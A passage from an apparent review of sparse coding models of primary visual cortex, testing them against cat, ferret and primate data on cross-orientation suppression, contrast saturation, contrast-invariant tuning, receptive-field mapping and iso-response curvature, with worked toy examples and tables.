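
Boutin and colleagues showed the trained network natural images and examined activity around places where V1 units responded strongly to an edge. Compared with no feedback, a feedback strength of 1 raised activity along the edge's axis by 16% and lowered it at the centre by 28%. At a strength of 4, the increase was 25% and the decrease 34%. Activity to the sides of the edge fell slightly, and the orientations there lined up better with the edge. Much of the alignment was already present without feedback, presumably because nearby edges in natural images tend to line up. Feedback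 also activated more V1 units, making the first layer's code less sparse.

The drop at the centre resembles surround suppression, but Boutin and colleagues varied the strength of the feedback and did not vary the surround. Testing a central stimulus with a ring around it at several feedback strengths would allow a direct comparison with neurons.

Experimenters can make a similar change in animals by silencing feedback. Angelucci and colleagues describe work by Nurminen and colleagues, who used light to silence the connections from V2 to V1 in marmosets. Weak light increased the preferred stimulus size of V1 neurons and reduced suppression from the nearer parts of the surround, which is consistent with feedback contributing to suppression. Stronger light reduced responses to stimuli of every size, which suggests that feedback also helps to sustain V1 responses in general. In the two-layer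 model, by contrast, removing feedback raised activity at the centre of the edge.

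## Testing cross-orientation suppression and contrast-invariant tuning

Cross-orientation suppression and contrast-invariant tuning both occur when the stimulus stays inside the classical receptive field. The basic model's lack of long-range connections should matter less here than it does for surround effects, because overlapping units cover the whole stimulus. It would therefore be a poor explanation if the model failed these tests.

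### The plaid test

Experimenters measure cross-orientation suppression with the masked-to-unmasked ratio, which is the response to a plaid (the test grating with the mask laid over it) divided by the response to the test grating alone. A ratio of 1 means that the mask has no effect, and 0 means that it silences the cell. The ratio depends on contrast, so experimenters repeat the measurement with the mask's contrast fixed and the test grating's contrast varied.

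Three units and an image made of two numbers are enough to show how competition can produce this suppression. The first number is the strength of the test and the second is the strength of the mask. The elements are

φ₁ = (1, 0)

φ₂ = (0, 1)

φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2

The first element, φ₁, matches the test, the second, φ₂, matches the mask, and the third, φ₃, matches an equal mixture of the two. φ₁ and φ₂ do not overlap, but φ₃ overlaps each of them by 0.707. The sparsity weight λ is 0.1.

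For the test alone, x = (1, 0), the first unit's coefficient is 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. The third unit's remaining drive is 0.707 − 0.707 × 0.90 = 0.071, which is below λ, so it stays silent. Adding a mask of strength 0.5 raises the third unit's drive to 1.061 and activates it. The two equations are then

a₁ = 0.9 − 0.707 a₃

a₃ = 0.961 − 0.707 a₁

and their solution is a₁ = 0.44 and a₃ = 0.65. The second unit's remaining drive is only 0.5 − 0.707 × 0.65 = 0.04, so it does not respond. When the mask is as strong as the test, the third unit represents the plaid by itself and the first unit falls silent.

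| Test | Mask | Drive of φ₁ | Drive of φ₃ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.65 |

The first unit's drive is 1 in the first three rows, so a linear-nonlinear unit would respond equally to all three images. The suppression comes entirely from φ₃, the element that overlaps both gratings. Without it, the first unit would respond with 0.90 however strong the mask was. The unit tuned to the mask is silent in every row, so this mechanism differs from the one physiologists long favoured, in which cells that prefer the mask's orientation directly inhibit the recorded cell.

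Doubling the strength of the test stimulus makes the suppression proportionally weaker. The mask subtracts 0.46 from the response in both cases, but the unmasked response grows from 0.90 to 1.90, so the masked response rises from 49% to 76% of the unmasked one.

The mask's contribution at a fixed point on the test grating also changes sign as real gratings drift. With x = (1, −0.5), the third unit's drive falls to 0.35 and the first unit responds with 0.90, as if the mask were absent. The mask therefore lowers the average response over many relative positions without ever raising the response at any of them, which a fixed filter with a threshold cannot do. Adding the element (1, −1)/√2 to the dictionary would produce the same suppression for both signs.

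The third element must overlap the other two strongly. If φ₁ and φ₂ are perpendicular and both active, they leave λ(φ₁ + φ₂) of the plaid unexplained. The third element's inner product with this remainder is λ times the sum of its two overlaps, so its unit becomes active only if that sum is greater than 1. In this example, the sum is 1.41. Among the round, striped elements in the previous section, one turned 45 degrees from both gratings overlaps each by only 0.24, so its unit would stay inactive. Only elements that are less selective for orientation could suppress a unit in this way, such as small elements with a single stripe, or elements shaped like a corner or a crossing. In the full model, gratings extend beyond any one element and activate many units at once, so this condition is only a guide there.

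### Suppression in the learned dictionary

Zhu and Rozell ran the plaid experiment on their learned dictionary and measured the responses by F1. Most units responded less to the plaid than to the test grating alone, and the suppression was stronger when the test grating had low contrast. An example unit's response also depended on the mask's orientation in much the same way as a cat simple cell's.

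Across the model population, the mean ratio of masked to unmasked response was 0.59 at low test contrast and 0.95 at high test contrast, compared with 0.11 and 0.71 in cat V1. The model therefore reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect. Zhu and Rozell understate the discrepancy by calling it small. At low test contrast, the mask removes 41% of the model's response and 89% of the cat neurons' response. At high test contrast, it removes 5% and 29%.

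Running inference closer to convergence might increase the suppression, as it does for large gratings, but the published plaid results use only the standard 25 steps per frame. A dictionary with few elements that overlap both gratings would also produce weak suppression. Zhu and Rozell instead suggest that the difference may come from their model's lack of contrast saturation.

### Why the basic model does not saturate

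The absence of saturation follows from the scaling rule that links λ to contrast. To state the rule exactly, let a(x, λ) be the coefficients that minimise the cost for image x and sparsity weight λ. For any positive number c,

a(cx, cλ) = c · a(x, λ)

To prove this, write the coefficients for the scaled image as cb. Their cost is

½‖cx − Φcb‖² + cλ Σ|cbᵢ| = c² (½‖x − Φb‖² + λ Σ|bᵢ|)

The bracket on the right is the original cost of b. Multiplying a cost by the positive number c² does not change which b makes it smallest, so the best b is a(x, λ) and the best coefficients for the scaled image are c times as large. (If several sets of coefficients tie for the minimum, the whole collection scales by c.)

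An experimenter who raises the contrast changes x and leaves λ alone. Replacing λ with λ/c in the rule gives

a(cx, λ) = c · a(x, λ/c)

At high contrast, λ/c is close to zero, so the pattern of activity stops changing and the response of every unit still active keeps growing in proportion to contrast. In the three-unit example with a mask half as strong as the test, the first unit's response is 0.5c − 0.059 once the contrast c exceeds 0.12. This gives responses of 0.44 at a contrast of 1, 4.94 at 10 and 49.94 at 100.

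Stopping the network early does not help. Multiplying the image, λ and all the internal states by c multiplies both sides of the locally competitive algorithm's update by c, so the rule holds at every step of a run that starts with all internal states at zero.

### Adding saturation through the penalty

The proof depends on the penalty growing in proportion to activity. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, replace it with a penalty that grows much faster at high activity. In the basic model, every active unit satisfies φᵢ · r = λ, where r is the residual. In theirs, the fixed charge λ becomes a function h of the unit's own activity:

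φᵢ · r = h(aᵢ)

If a unit has no active competitors and its drive is d, this condition becomes d − a = h(a). A modeller can therefore choose h to produce almost any rising response curve. For example, Lian and Burkitt derive the h that gives

a = 3d²/(4 + d²)

This response is 1.5 for a drive of 2 and 2.88 for a drive of 10, and it never reaches 3. The curve is a standard description of contrast saturation. A one-neuron normalisation model has the same response curve, and they use this match to connect the two theories.

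A network that has to learn its dictionary puts further constraints on h. In their simulations, a charge that simply increases in proportion to activity did not produce elements like simple-cell receptive fields. They therefore use a charge that rises steeply from zero, flattens out at 0.5 when activity reaches 0.5, and then climbs exponentially:

h(a) = 0.5 exp[((a − 0.5)/0.5)⁴] for a above 0.5

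An isolated unit with this penalty gives a response of 1.0 at a drive of about 2.4, and the drive must increase about tenfold to raise the response to 1.2.

Lian and Burkitt trained this network on patches of natural images and examined 37 units with well-centred, striped elements. The units' responses to gratings levelled off as contrast rose. When Lian and Burkitt removed the charge after training, one unit's curve became a straight line, as the scaling rule predicts for λ = 0. Three other choices of h gave curves of different shapes. Cat neurons also vary, and some saturate early while others do not saturate at all. These results show that saturation is compatible with learning realistic elements, but they do not explain why neurons saturate, because the modellers built the ceiling into the penalty.

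A ceiling on each unit's output probably would not close the gap in the plaid test either. It would compress large responses more than small ones, bringing the masked and unmasked responses closer together. If the responses of 1.90 and 1.44 in the three-unit example pass through the curve a/(1 + a), they become 0.66 and 0.59, and the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.90, further from the cat data. A ceiling inside the network would also limit the competing units, so its full effect is hard to predict. Lian and Burkitt measured contrast curves but not responses to plaids. Saturation is more likely to strengthen masking if it acts on the input, before the units compete.

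### Suppression that begins in the thalamus

V1 receives its input from relay cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus, and the responses of these cells do saturate with contrast. In *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex*, Priebe and Ferster (2008) argue that this saturation, together with rectification in the same cells, explains most cross-orientation suppression without any competition in the cortex. Rectification cuts off the lower part of a cell's response because its firing rate cannot fall below zero.

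Their model simple cell adds up the responses of relay cells whose small receptive fields lie in a row. A relay cell has no preferred orientation, so it responds equally well to the test and mask gratings. When both gratings are present with equal contrast, some relay cells sit where light bars cross light bars and dark bars cross dark bars, and the local contrast there is twice that of the test alone. Others sit where the light bars of one grating always cancel the dark bars of the other, so the light there doesn't change.

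If relay cells responded in proportion to contrast, one cell's response would double while another's fell to zero, and the simple cell's total input would not change. With saturation, the cell that receives twice the contrast responds only slightly more, but the other's response still falls to zero. The modulation of the total input drops by about 15% for a high-contrast test and almost 50% for a low-contrast one. The drop is larger for a low-contrast test because a high-contrast mask already holds the relay cells near the top of their range, where the test can change their responses only a little.

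Priebe and Ferster compared this prediction with recordings from their 2006 study, in which they measured both membrane potential and spikes in cat simple cells. The sparse coding model's ratios are surprisingly close to the membrane potential data.

| Masked-to-unmasked ratio | Low test contrast | High test contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Cat spikes | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Cat membrane potential | 0.48 | 0.91 |
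| Thalamic input model | about 0.50 | about 0.85 |
| Sparse coding coefficients | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the spike threshold, which exaggerates any drop in membrane potential. Averaged over many trials, a cell's firing rate rises roughly as a power of its depolarisation (how far the potential is above its resting level), with an exponent usually between 2.5 and 5. Cubing the membrane potential ratios gives 0.11 and 0.75, close to the ratios for spikes. Cubing the sparse coding ratios gives 0.21 and 0.86, which removes much of their gap from the spike ratios, but not all of it. However, the coefficients would then represent something like membrane potential instead of firing rate, and the modeller would have to reinterpret the other effects in the same way.

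Priebe and Ferster list several findings about the timing and tuning of the suppression that also point to the thalamus. A mask shown to one eye has little effect on the response to a test shown to the other, although most cortical cells receive input from both eyes. Masks that drift too fast for most cortical cells to follow still suppress strongly. Prolonged exposure to high contrast greatly reduces most cortical responses but leaves the suppression intact. The suppression also begins at the same moment as the response, which leaves no time for a cortical circuit to act.

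Suppression by fast masks is particularly hard to explain with sparse coding in V1. A unit can compete only when it is active, so a mask that changes too fast for V1 cells to follow should activate few competitors. Zhu and Rozell accept that nonlinear thalamic input might serve a similar purpose to competition within the cortex. But if the thalamus reduces a neuron's drive before it reaches the cortex, cross-orientation suppression is not evidence for competition between V1 neurons.

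The thalamic account predicts that the mask should substantially raise the average input to a simple cell, but recordings do not show a large rise. Priebe and Ferster suggest that this may be partly because many simple cells get less than half of their excitation from the thalamus and because synapses from the thalamus weaken with use. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) list this weakening, called synaptic depression, as a separate explanation of the suppression, alongside cortical inhibition and nonlinear relay cells.

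There is also evidence that the cortex contributes. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* compares regions of cat visual cortex where neighbouring neurons prefer similar orientations with points called pinwheel centres, around which preferences change rapidly from one neuron to the next. Contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression differ between the two. The paper attributes this to excitation from neighbouring neurons with similar tuning and inhibition from neurons without orientation tuning. Differences in thalamic input between the sites could in principle contribute, but a purely thalamic account does not obviously explain why suppression would follow the cortical map.

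Wang, Palmigiano and colleagues directly tested how much cortex contributes to cross-orientation suppression in ferrets. They used patterned light to activate excitatory and inhibitory cells in selected orientation columns, which are patches of cortex whose neurons prefer similar orientations. Activating the columns that preferred the orthogonal orientation suppressed the recorded neurons less than an orthogonal grating did. They conclude that cortical circuits do not produce a large fraction of the suppression.

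This result is strong evidence against direct inhibition from orthogonal columns, but the three-unit example also predicts it. Replacing the mask with an extra drive of 0.5 to the second unit alone makes that unit respond at 0.40 and leaves the first unit at 0.90. A visual mask lowers the first unit's response to 0.44 because it also drives the third unit. To test sparse coding, an experimenter would need to identify the neurons that respond best to the plaid and silence them while showing it. If competition causes the suppression, the recorded neuron's response should recover.

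Other work suggests that suppression inside the receptive field depends on specific image features. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 V1 neurons in two macaques viewing natural images. They trained a neural network on the recordings and used it to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million images. In many neurons that fire steadily at rest, one set of features raises firing and a different set lowers it. Karantzas and colleagues matched the images for overall contrast within the receptive field, but note that this does not remove every effect of contrast. Suppression by particular features is more consistent with competition between elements than with a general reduction in gain. But the basic sparse coding model can't reproduce the whole finding, because a blank image gives every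 unit a coefficient of zero and coefficients cannot go lower.

### Orientation tuning and the iceberg effect

The second test checks whether a neuron's orientation tuning keeps the same width at every contrast. A fixed threshold alone would produce the iceberg effect, in which tuning widens as contrast rises.

The three-unit example shows how competition limits this widening. Write the input as

x = c (cos θ, sin θ)

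where c is the contrast and θ is the direction of the input in the plane of the two numbers. A direction of 0 degrees is the pure test and 90 degrees is the pure mask. While the first and third units are both active, the first unit's response is

a₁ = c (cos θ − sin θ) − 0.059

The response of φ₁ reaches zero when cos θ − sin θ equals 0.059/c. As contrast rises, this cutoff angle moves towards 45 degrees but never passes it. The dictionary sets this limit, because the input points along φ₃ at 45 degrees, and beyond that φ₂ and φ₃ represent the input better than any combination that includes φ₁. For a filter with a threshold, the cutoff can approach 90 degrees, where the filter's drive reaches zero.

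The comparison unit has the same filter φ₁, no competitors, and a threshold of 0.24, chosen so that both units stop responding at the same direction when the contrast is 0.3. The half-height direction is where the response drops to half its value at 0 degrees.

| Contrast | Competing unit falls silent | Thresholded filter falls silent | Competing unit at half height | Thresholded filter at half height |
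|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37° | 37° | 23° | 26° |
| 1 | 43° | 76° | 24° | 52° |
| 5 | 44.5° | 87° | 24° | 58° |

These angles are directions in a toy input plane, not grating orientations. An input at 45 degrees is an equal mixture of test and mask, whereas turning a real grating by 45 degrees produces another grating. The table shows how competition can stabilise tuning, but its tuning widths are not predictions for V1 neurons.

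Lowering the filter's threshold would make its tuning more stable but also much broader. With a threshold of 0.1, equal to λ, its half-height direction would go from 48 degrees at the lowest contrast to 59 at the highest. A threshold narrows the tuning only when the drive is not far above it, which is also where changes in contrast alter the width most. Competition narrows the tuning differently, because a competitor's activity grows with the unit's own drive.

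Zhu and Rozell propose a similar explanation for their learned dictionary. At orientations far from a unit's preferred one, other units represent the grating better. Each may overlap the recorded unit only slightly, but all of them become more active as contrast rises, so their combined inhibition grows with the unit's drive.

To measure the effect across the population, they recorded tuning curves at five contrasts from 0.1 to 0.5 and fitted a bell curve to each. They then fitted a straight line to the curves' half-width at half-height (1.17 times the standard deviation) as a function of contrast. A slope of zero means that the width does not change with contrast. With contrast on a scale up to 100, the mean slope was 0.032 in the model and 0.002 in ferret V1. The model's average half-width would grow by only about 3 degrees over the entire scale.

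The thresholded neuron in the opening section, whose half-width grew from 9 to 20 degrees between contrasts of 0.25 and 1, would have a slope of about 0.15 on the same scale. The model's widening is about a fifth of that. The slopes of individual model neurons also cluster around zero more tightly than the ferret's, so the small mean does not come from large increases and decreases cancelling out. The model matches the experimental results much better here than in the plaid test.

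*Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* compares the units of a related model with the same ferret data and also finds that most slopes are close to zero. The effect therefore does not depend on one particular dictionary or network.

Saturation could still broaden tuning as contrast rises. If each unit has its own ceiling, the response at the best orientation approaches it first, and responses at other orientations then catch up. For an isolated unit with Lian and Burkitt's penalty, an orientation that provides half the best drive evokes 67% of the peak response when the best drive is 2.4. When the best drive is 24.5, it evokes 97%, so the tuning curve is almost flat.

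Competition may prevent this in the full network. Lian and Burkitt showed gratings turned 30 degrees from the best orientation and found that one typical unit's responses were 0.75 times its responses to the best grating. But a single ratio for each unit does not show whether tuning width stays constant. Anyone who adds saturation to the model should repeat the contrast-invariance test, because real neurons have both saturation and contrast-invariant tuning.

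### Contrast invariance from noise

*Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex* (Finn, 2007) gives a feedforward explanation of contrast-invariant tuning, developed with Priebe and Ferster. In this explanation, a neuron's membrane potential varies randomly from trial to trial, so the neuron sometimes fires even when its average potential is below the spike threshold. Averaging over trials therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual curve, close to a power law, which narrows orientation tuning by about the same amount at every contrast.

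A power law alone does not fully explain contrast-invariant tuning. Relay cells respond to gratings at every orientation, so a high-contrast grating at the worst orientation can depolarise a simple cell more than a low-contrast grating at the best one. But the simple cell fires more to the low-contrast grating. A power law, or any other fixed function that rises with the average potential, would predict more firing to the high-contrast grating.

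The variation in membrane potential also depends on contrast. Priebe and Ferster report that in 52 simple cells, the standard deviation of the potential at the peak of the response was on average 38% higher at low contrast than at high contrast. Suppose, for example, that the spike threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, that a high-contrast grating at the worst orientation raises the average potential by 5 millivolts, and that a low-contrast grating at the best orientation raises it by 4. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millivolts for the high-contrast grating and 4.1 for the low-contrast one, the potential exceeds the threshold 4.8% of the time at high contrast and about 7% of the time at low contrast. If the standard deviation were 3 for both, the low-contrast figure would be only 2.3%, which is lower than the high-contrast figure.

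This account uses measured properties of real neurons and doesn't require competition. Both explanations predict contrast-invariant spiking, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Recordings from inside the cells are more informative. In 120 cat simple cells, a grating at right angles to the preferred orientation depolarised the cell, on average, 43% as much as the best grating did. Cells that received a larger share of their excitation from the thalamus depolarised more, as the feedforward account predicts.

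The locally competitive algorithm makes a different prediction if its internal state stands for membrane potential. Half a cycle of drift turns a grating into its negative. Because the dictionary also contains the negative of every element, this reversal flips the sign of the combined effect of drive and competition on a silent unit. The two halves of the cycle cancel, so an orthogonal grating that evokes no response should cause no average depolarisation. The recordings contradict this, which counts against reading the algorithm as a literal description of V1's circuitry, although the coefficients could still match firing rates.

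Some of the invariance may also come from how experimenters present their stimuli. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, point out that earlier studies in rodents and carnivores showed each grating long enough, for example four seconds, for neurons to adapt to its contrast. They recorded from marmosets, flashed each grating for only 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes rest on one point, and randomized the order of the contrasts. The tuning was then about 11% narrower at medium contrast than at high contrast. The sparse coding model has no adaptation, and its tuning also widens slightly with contrast, so the marmoset data may be a fairer comparison than the ferret data. A modeller could check this by giving the model the same brief, static gratings and choosing three contrasts for each unit, as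 Nowak and Barone did for each neuron.

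## Comparing a unit's measured receptive field with its dictionary element

In the simulated experiments so far, a unit's dictionary element serves as its classical receptive field. Zhu and Rozell support this with a mapping experiment using sparse dots, but do not show the results. A receptive field that matches the dictionary element when mapped with dots may not match it when mapped with other stimuli, because the stimuli determine which units compete.

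### Mapping with isolated dots

In 1996, Olshausen and Field mapped units' receptive fields with single lit pixels and got maps very similar to the dictionary elements. They whitened each pixel stimulus the same way they had whitened their photographs, and published the maps for one row of the dictionary.

The similarity is easier to understand if we write competition in terms of the image. The amount that competition subtracts from unit i is φᵢ · x′, where x′ is the part of the reconstruction that comes from the other units. Suppose the dot has brightness b and sits at pixel p, and the other units reconstruct it as a dimmer dot of brightness kb in the same place. While the unit is active, its coefficient is

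aᵢ = (1 − k) b φᵢ(p) − λ

If k is about the same everywhere, competition makes the map fainter without changing its shape, and λ trims the weak edges.

This assumption is plausible for a large dictionary because elements that share a pixel may have little else in common. If two elements both have a value of 0.2 at the lit pixel, that pixel contributes only 0.04 to their overlap, and the rest of the overlap can have either sign. The units' contributions elsewhere in the image therefore tend to cancel. A long bar, by contrast, activates units whose elements match along much of its length, so their overlaps are mostly large and positive.

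The assumption fails in the four-pixel example. A dot on either of the first two pixels activates only the short-bar unit, because its element fits the dot better. The long-bar unit responds only to dots on the last two pixels, so its map is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4), although its element covers all four pixels equally. The short-bar unit's map, (0.61, 0.61, 0, 0), has exactly the same shape as its element.

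### Averaging over random images

Reverse correlation, the method physiologists use to recover a linear-nonlinear model's filter, averages random noise images weighted by the responses they evoked. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same variance s² in every pixel, a result called Stein's lemma gives the map that this average approaches:

average of x a(x) = s² × average of ∇a(x)

Here the gradient ∇a(x) describes how much the response changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. For a linear-nonlinear unit, the gradient is always a multiple of the filter w, so the method recovers the filter's shape for any output nonlinearity whose average slope is not zero. For a sparse coding unit, the gradient is the effective filter of the current active set, or zero when the unit is inactive. The map is therefore an average over many effective filters, weighted by how often the noise produces each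 one.

The averaging can hide strong competition. If one competitor gives the effective filter a negative weight on some pattern, and another gives it an equal positive weight just as often, the two weights cancel. The map then matches the dictionary element even though the unit's response is far from linear.

Olshausen (2001), in *Visual Systems*, compared a learned element with a white-noise map made from 1,440 trials with 144-pixel patches, or only ten trials per pixel. Even for a linear unit, sampling error alone would leave an angle of about 18 degrees between the map and the true filter when both are treated as vectors. Comparing the two pictures by eye is therefore a weak test. Olshausen also plotted the unit's response against the linear prediction, which can show nonlinear behaviour that does not appear in the map.

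The lemma no longer applies when photographs replace the noise, because photographs are not Gaussian. Even a linear-nonlinear unit can give a biased map. For a sparse coding unit, the map also depends on which competitors the photographs activate, so two sets of photographs can produce different maps for the same unit.

### Mapping with gratings

An experimenter can also map a receptive field by adding up gratings of many orientations, frequencies and phases, each weighted by the response it evoked. For a linear unit, this gives the same map as measuring with dots. An output nonlinearity is enough to make the two maps differ, even if units don't compete.

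Suppose a unit's filter is a striped patch with a Gaussian envelope of standard deviation σ, and the unit squares the positive part of its drive. Squaring the responses to dots reduces the envelope's standard deviation to σ/√2. Squaring the responses to gratings narrows the range of spatial frequencies by the same factor, which widens the patch to a standard deviation of √2σ. The receptive field mapped with gratings is therefore twice as wide as the one mapped with dots and has about twice as many stripes.

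*Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1* (Yeh, 2017) reports a difference of this kind in recordings from 206 units. Maps made with gratings were more elongated and had more ON and OFF regions than maps made with sparse dots. Squaring could explain the extra regions, but not the elongation, because it changes a patch's length and width by the same factor.

An experimenter can remove the effect of the output nonlinearity by adjusting the contrast of each stimulus until the response reaches a fixed level. For a linear-nonlinear unit whose output rises with its drive, the required contrast is inversely proportional to the drive from that stimulus at full contrast. Maps made from the reciprocal of the required contrast should therefore agree for dots and gratings. If they still differ, a single filter followed by an output nonlinearity cannot explain the unit's behaviour.

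### Searching for the best stimulus

Another approach is to look for the image that evokes the largest response at a fixed overall contrast. In a model, this means repeatedly changing the image along the gradient of the response. Physiologists cannot compute this gradient for a real neuron, so Karantzas and colleagues searched in the network they had trained on their recordings, starting from noise images. They also screened natural images separately, which guards against a search that gets stuck at a local peak.

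A sparse coding unit usually responds most strongly to its own dictionary element. Among images of length L, the drive φᵢ · x is at most L, and only the image Lφᵢ reaches L. For that image, only unit i is active, and its response is L − λ. Competitors with positive overlap can only lower the unit's response to other images, so the element is the best stimulus unless competitors with negative overlap raise the response to another image above L − λ.

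Field and Vilanker, in *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, compared each unit's best stimulus with its receptive field as measured with spots or gratings. In four-times overcomplete dictionaries, the angle between the two was typically 40 degrees. The cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77, so a linear unit with the measured field as its filter would respond to the true best stimulus only 77% as strongly as to its own best stimulus.

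The 1996 maps may have shown a closer match partly because their dictionary was different. Olshausen estimates that whitened patches fill only about three-quarters of the dimensions of pixel space. If this also holds for the 1996 patches, their 256 pixels had about 192 usable dimensions. The dictionary had 192 elements, so it was hardly overcomplete and probably produced much less competition. Olshausen and Field also judged the match by eye, and two striped patterns 40 degrees apart can still look similar.

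### Iso-response contours

A map gives one pattern per unit, while an iso-response contour shows how the unit responds to other patterns. To draw a contour, an experimenter mixes two patterns in many proportions and strengths, then connects the mixtures that evoke the same response.

For a linear-nonlinear unit, the contours are always straight. Take any image x and any pattern e that does not drive the filter, so that w · e = 0. Adding any amount t of this pattern gives

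f(w · (x + te)) = f(w · x + t w · e) = f(w · x)

The response is the same all along the line through x in the direction of e. In a two-dimensional plane that contains w, this line is perpendicular to w. Every contour is therefore a straight line perpendicular to the filter, whatever the shape of f. (If f is flat over some range, such as below a threshold, a whole region has the same response, but its edges are still straight.)

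Lengthening a bar or adding a perpendicular mask moves the stimulus along such a line. If the response drops, the stimulus has crossed to a contour of lower response, which can happen only if the contours are bent or tilted.

Three elements in a plane show how competition bends them:

φ₁ = (1, 0)

φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

φ₃ = (0.6, −0.8)

The dictionary also contains their negatives, and λ is 0.1. For an image (p, q), p is the drive to the first unit and q is the amount of a pattern that does not drive it. When q is between −0.05 and 0.05 and p is above 0.1, the first unit is active alone and responds with p − 0.1. When q is larger, the second unit also becomes active, and when q is more negative, the third does. In both cases the first unit's response, while it remains active, is

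a₁ = p − 0.75|q| − 0.0625

| Value of q | Linear-nonlinear response at p = 1 | Competing unit's response at p = 1 | Value of p that keeps the competing unit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ±0.4 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| ±0.8 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| ±1.2 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.86 |

The linear-nonlinear unit in the table has φ₁ as its filter and a threshold of 0.1, so its contour at 0.9 is the straight line p = 1. The last column gives the competing unit's contour, which is a V with a blunt tip pointing at the origin. Its arms bend away from the origin because, as q moves away from zero, it takes more of the unit's own pattern to keep the response constant. White noise makes q positive as often as negative, so a noise map of this unit would be exactly proportional to φ₁ and would not show the bend.

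This kind of bend needs competitors on both sides. Without φ₃ and its negative, the upper arm is unchanged, but the lower arm leans towards the origin, because the negative of φ₂ overlaps φ₁ negatively and raises the first unit's response. The contour is then a tilted straight line, apart from a short step in the middle. The image of length 1 that evokes the largest response changes from φ₁, which evokes 0.90, to (0.8, −0.6), which evokes 1.00. With φ₃ restored, the latter image evokes only 0.29.

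A dictionary of two elements in two dimensions is complete but not overcomplete. If a negative element is counted as a negative coefficient, its coefficients are close to a linear function of the image when λ is small compared with the image, so the contour straightens out. Strong bending therefore depends on having more elements than dimensions.

### Selectivity and hyperselectivity

Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, distinguish classic selectivity, which is which stimulus drives a neuron best, from hyperselectivity, which is how quickly the response drops around that stimulus. They measure hyperselectivity by the curvature of the iso-response surface, the equivalent of a contour in the full space of images. The linear-nonlinear and competing units above have the same best stimulus, but only the competing unit is hyperselective.

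Vilankar and Field found that sparse coding bends these surfaces, and that the bending increases with overcompleteness. It also allows combinations that a linear filter cannot have. A filter confined to a small area has to respond to a wide range of spatial frequencies, but a hyperselective neuron can have a compact field and still be narrowly tuned. They find hyperselectivity in gain-control models and some linear-nonlinear models too, so it is not unique to sparse coding. (The linear-nonlinear models in question must have more than one filter or stage, since the proof above rules it out for a single filter.)

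Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016), in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, classify nonlinear effects more generally by the direction of curvature. A neuron is more selective if its contours bend away from the origin and more tolerant if they bend around it. The paper attributes end-stopping and gain control to curvature away from the origin. An idealised complex cell, which ignores the phase of a grating, is an example of tolerance and has circular contours. Golden and colleagues found only contours that bend away from the origin in standard sparse coding, which fits its role as a model of simple cells.

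The effect of λ is less clear. Vilanker, Golden and Field, in *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, trained three elements on two-dimensional data and found nearly straight contours at a λ of 0.001 and curved ones at 0.25. At the lower value, all three units were active for almost every input. This should not happen with an absolute-value penalty, because the minimum almost always has no more active units than the data has dimensions, here two. Under the scaling rule, a smaller λ only shrinks the pattern of contours towards the origin, without removing the bends. Their result is therefore probably due to a different penalty or to inference that stopped early.

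### Measuring curvature in a learned dictionary

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature across populations of units. They trained dictionaries of 512, 1,024 and 2,560 elements on natural image patches of 256 pixels, and picked 100 units at random from each. For every unit they examined 600 planes with the unit's own element as one axis. The other axis pointed towards a randomly chosen competitor's element in half of the planes and in a random direction in the rest. They ran inference on a grid of 900 images in each plane, or 54 million images per dictionary.

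They then fitted one parabola to the contour at half the maximum response and another to the drop in response along a line perpendicular to the element. These correspond to the last two columns of the table above. In nearly all planes containing another unit's element, both curves bent toward greater selectivity. The bending was stronger in larger dictionaries and weaker in the random planes.

Mirroring the contours before fitting them could exaggerate the result. According to the appendix of Paiton (2020), the fits used only the half of each contour on the competitor's side, plus its mirror image. This turns a straight but tilted contour into a V, which would count as a bend. But tilt alone is unlikely to explain the finding. The contour tilts away from the origin when the competitor's overlap is positive and towards the origin when it is negative. If randomly chosen elements overlap positively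 and negatively about equally often, tilt would produce inward curvature in about half of the planes. Fitting the two halves of each contour separately would show whether mirroring exaggerated the result.

### Do bent contours make units more selective?

To test orientation tuning, Paiton and colleagues compared three networks with 768 units each: a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder whose units pass their drive through a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve), and sparse coding with the locally competitive algorithm. They trained all three on the same million natural patches. They showed each unit gratings at its element's strongest spatial frequency, at 16 orientations and 8 phases, and averaged over phase. They summarised the tuning by the circular variance

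V = 1 − |Σ aⱼ exp(2iθⱼ)| / Σ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the mean response at orientation θⱼ. V is 0 for a unit that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

The sparse coding units were the most sharply tuned at every spatial frequency. However, the networks had learned different weights, so the difference does not come from competition alone. Paiton and colleagues also warn that gratings are a poor test of hyperselectivity, because a linear filter can be sharply tuned to gratings just by being very long.

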